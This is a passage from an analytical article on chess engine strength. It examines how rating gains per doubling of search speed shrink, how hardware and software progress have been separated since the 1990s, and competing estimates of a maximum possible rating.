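Testers can change the draw rate by choosing different openings. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, compares version 17 with version 14 at equal thinking time. Version 17 was 164 points stronger in games that began from positions favouring one side, but only 72 points stronger from balanced openings. The same improvement can therefore add twice as many rating points on one list as on another. Forecasters in the 1990s had less reason to worry about this, since Kasparov and Deep Blue drew only five of their twelve games.

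### One program at many speeds

Programs now prune their searches so heavily that depth is a poor guide to strength. In a test reported on rebel13.nl, ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched four plies, but 30% when both searched twelve. Later tests therefore mostly measure search effort by positions searched or thinking time.

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos tested Houdini 3, then one of the strongest programs, by limiting how many positions it could examine per move. He played a copy limited to 4,000 positions against one limited to 2,000, then 8,000 against 4,000, and so on through 13 doublings. The first six matches had about 5,000 games each and the last four about 1,000.

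| Positions per move | Gain from doubling | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 27% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 43% |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 | 57% |
| 8 million to 16 million | 68 | 67% |

Each doubling added less than the one before. Laskos gave a rule of thumb for the whole range:

gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

Here N is the number of positions per move before the doubling. The rule can be applied to the forecasts of the 1990s, but the result depends on how one matches Houdini to the older machines. Deep Thought examined about 135 million positions per move and Deep Blue about 23 billion. If Houdini's search grew from the first figure to the second, both well beyond anything Laskos tested, the rule would give it an average of about 40 points per doubling.

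Houdini made far better use of each position than Deep Thought did. Laskos put Houdini's rating at 3170 on a computer rating list when it examined about 130 million positions per move. Counting back from there, it was near 2560, about Deep Thought's level, with only 512,000 positions per move, and it reached about 2850 with 4 million. It gained an average of 96 points for each of those three doublings, close to Newborn's old rule of 100.

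Matching by rating is probably fairer, because extra search helps by correcting mistakes, and weaker players make more of them. The figure of 96 is still probably too high for games against people, since it comes from self-play and a list that rates programs against each other. Even counting the gains from better software, Deep Blue improved on Deep Thought by about 48 points per doubling, which is nearer the lower figure.

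The rebel13.nl matches of 2021 also show how much the gain depends on the program. The columns give the rating points each program gained when its thinking time per move doubled.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
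| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Tests of Fruit alone would have suggested that the gain from each doubling was constant over a sixteenfold increase in time. Stockfish 14 came out a year and a half after Stockfish 11 but gained less than half as much from most doublings. Between the two releases, Stockfish's programmers replaced a hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network, which may have left fewer mistakes for a longer search to correct.

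Earlier versions of Stockfish also gained less from each doubling as they searched more. In tests on rebel13.nl, Stockfish 9 gained 109 rating points from a doubling when it had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 when it had 20 minutes. The longest match had just 100 games. Stockfish 8 gained around 300 points per doubling in very small searches but fewer than 70 at about a million positions per move, where Houdini still gained 93.

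Forecasters also assumed that the gains from separate doublings add up. Uri Blass questioned this in the thread that Laskos started, guessing that a copy of an engine given four times as many positions would gain less than two separate doublings imply. Laskos expected it to gain slightly more. The rebel13.nl results are mixed. Stockfish 9 gained 253 points from an eightfold increase in time, compared with 286 for three doublings added together, while Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 185 from a sixteenfold increase, compared with 154 for four doublings. Neither difference is large compared with the uncertainty about the gain per doubling.

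### Why the historical line stayed straight

A forecaster who looked only at these tests would expect ratings to level off as computers got faster. The record of actual machines shows much less sign of this. Thompson and colleagues collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to 31 observations of rating and search speed:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

Each tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, give or take about 32. This equals 73 points per doubling, or 188 per ply at a branching factor of six, so the old figure of 200 points per ply fits the field's history fairly well. The fitted line gives about 2500 for Deep Thought, close to its actual rating of 2552. It gives 3040 for Deep Blue, which is too high by most estimates but within the line's typical error of 180 points.

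Differences in speed explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attributed the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. Software's share of the progress could be larger than 12%, because a line fitted to speed alone also includes the effect of software improvements made in the same years.

On average, ratings rose 37.6 points a year while search speed grew by 38% a year, a little under half a doubling. If a doubling was worth 73 points, speed accounted for 34 of the points gained each year. If a doubling was worth 40, speed accounted for about 19 and software for the other 19, but the fitted line would look the same.

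Thompson and colleagues answered the general worry about cause and effect by noting that engineers run experiments in which more computing power improves performance. Self-play matches show this in chess, but the improvement ranges from over 300 rating points to under 30, so the matches cannot justify a single figure for all machines. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the changes to algorithms needed to use it.

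The best computer rating can therefore rise in a straight line even if each program gains less from every further doubling of speed. Suppose a program gains 80 points from its first doubling, 60 from the second and 40 from the third. If programmers add nothing during the first doubling, 20 points during the second and 40 during the third, the best rating still rises by 80 points each time. A chart of record holders shows only one or two ratings for each program, and the next program, which is stronger at the same speed, replaces the old one before its gains have shrunk much.

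The rise in ratings after 1997 is hard to explain by hardware alone. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while ratings kept climbing. However, their ratings from 2006 onward are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because they are based on games between programs instead of games against people.

### What better software was worth

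The cleanest way to measure improvement in software is to run old and new programs on the same computer. Computer Chess Index (2026) did this with versions of Stockfish on an ordinary desktop processor, at three speeds of play.

| Version | Released | 8 seconds per game | 1 minute per game | 2 minutes 24 seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
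| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

Each side also had a little extra time for every move. Stockfish 12, the first version with the neural network, was 90 to 168 points stronger than Stockfish 11. This was more than Stockfish 11 gained from any single doubling of its thinking time at the slower speeds of play.

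At the slowest speed of play, Stockfish gained 356 points in just over nine years on unchanged hardware. That is about 38 points a year, as much as hardware and software together had added per year on average since 1957. Stockfish gained 54 points a year up to version 14 and 22 a year after it.

The slowdown looks different if one measures progress by thinking time instead of rating points. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in very fast games, and about sixteen times as long in slower ones. The figure of sixteen is an extrapolation, because the tests gave Stockfish 14 at most eight times as long, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead. Six to sixteen times is 2.6 to 4 doublings in just over three years, compared with 1.6 for computers that double in speed every two years. Programmers were still making large improvements,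 but these added few rating points because so many games were drawn.

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486, a home computer processor, from 1994. Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions per second on a 75 MHz Pentium, a similar processor, and Deep Blue averaged 20,000 times as many. If the estimate is right, better software could replace more than 14 doublings of search speed, and IBM needed 480 special chips mainly because nobody yet knew how to write such a program.

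The estimate starts with Stockfish 8's rating on a fast computer and subtracts the points it lost each time its thinking time was halved. Self-play tends to exaggerate such losses, so the program might have been stronger on the old processor than the estimate suggests. But the starting rating came from games between programs and may be too high on the human scale. An error of 100 or 200 points would move the date by a few years at most, because doubling the computing power adds so many points when a program runs that slowly.

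Hardware and software progress are not fully separate, however. From about 2011, programmers tested each change in 10,000 or more fast games, because smaller samples could not detect an improvement of a few rating points. The Stockfish project trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions. Nobody had the computers to do this in 1994. Part of the improvement credited to software in the tests therefore came from faster machines used in development rather than in play.

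### Is there a highest possible rating?

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, argues that no player will ever exceed a rating of about 4000. He believes that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. If so, a program good enough to hold the draw cannot lose, and its opponent gains nothing by calculating further. This is a good argument that ratings among programs must level off, but it does not determine at what level. Friedel calls 4000 an estimate and gives no calculation for it.

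Regan had worked out a limit from draws in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014). Suppose the weaker player draws a fraction q of the games and loses the rest. The rating formula then limits the stronger player's lead:

maximum lead = 400 × log10((2 − q) / q)

If a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against a program, the program's lead is 798 points and its rating cannot exceed 3600. To reach 4000, the program could concede only one draw in 500 games. Regan thought that the best programs of 2014, rated about 3300, might already be able to draw one game in five against any opponent, which would keep even a perfect player below 3700.

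Other people have estimated the limit by extending curves fitted to engine matches. Their answers differ by more than 1,000 points.

| Estimate | Basis | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Laskos, Houdini 3 | Adding up all future gains on a fitted curve | 4810 |
| A reply to Laskos | Same matches, using the rule of thumb | 4540 to 4590 |
| Don Dailey, Komodo's original author | Fitted curve | 4210 |
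| Friedel | Chess is a draw | About 4000 |
| Laskos, Komodo | Level at which every game is a draw | 3700 to 3800 |

Marcel posted Dailey's figure in *Elo Increase per Doubling*, where Dailey also described the exercise as "just for fun". The Komodo estimate comes from the thread *Doubling of time control*. Laskos's answers from two programs differed by about 1,000 points, which suggests that the limit can't be determined from either curve.

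The choice of curve determines whether the total predicted gain has a limit. In Laskos's fit for Houdini, the gain from the nth doubling eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n^1.59, so the total is finite, whereas gains that shrank in proportion to 1/n would add up without limit. Thirteen matches cannot reliably show which curve holds far beyond the speeds tested.

Some rating lists already include programs rated above 4000. The Stockfish project notes that version 15.1 passed that mark, and explains that a rating depends on the openings, the time allowed, the other programs on the list and the rating chosen as the list's starting point. Friedel's figure of 4000 is therefore a prediction only if the rating list is specified.

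Today's best programs gain little from faster hardware. In a March forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) wrote that doubling a program's speed used to add about 70 rating points but now adds almost none. Another forum member objected that, if so, repeatedly halving a program's thinking time would not weaken it. The Computer Chess Index ratings suggest a small gain. If its lists share the same zero point, Stockfish 18 gained 25 points per doubling between eight-second and one-minute games, compared with 85 for Stockfish 8. The gain is probably smaller at tournament speeds, because the programs draw nearly every game from balanced openings.

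Software continues to add more than that. The Stockfish project reported that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. With the balanced openings of the Computer Chess Index, version 18 gained only 10 to 31 points.

No one can check any of these figures against human players any more. If Stockfish 18's rating of 3665 were accurate on the human scale, Kasparov at his peak would draw about one game in 55 and lose the rest. A grandmaster would have to play hundreds of games against it to test that.
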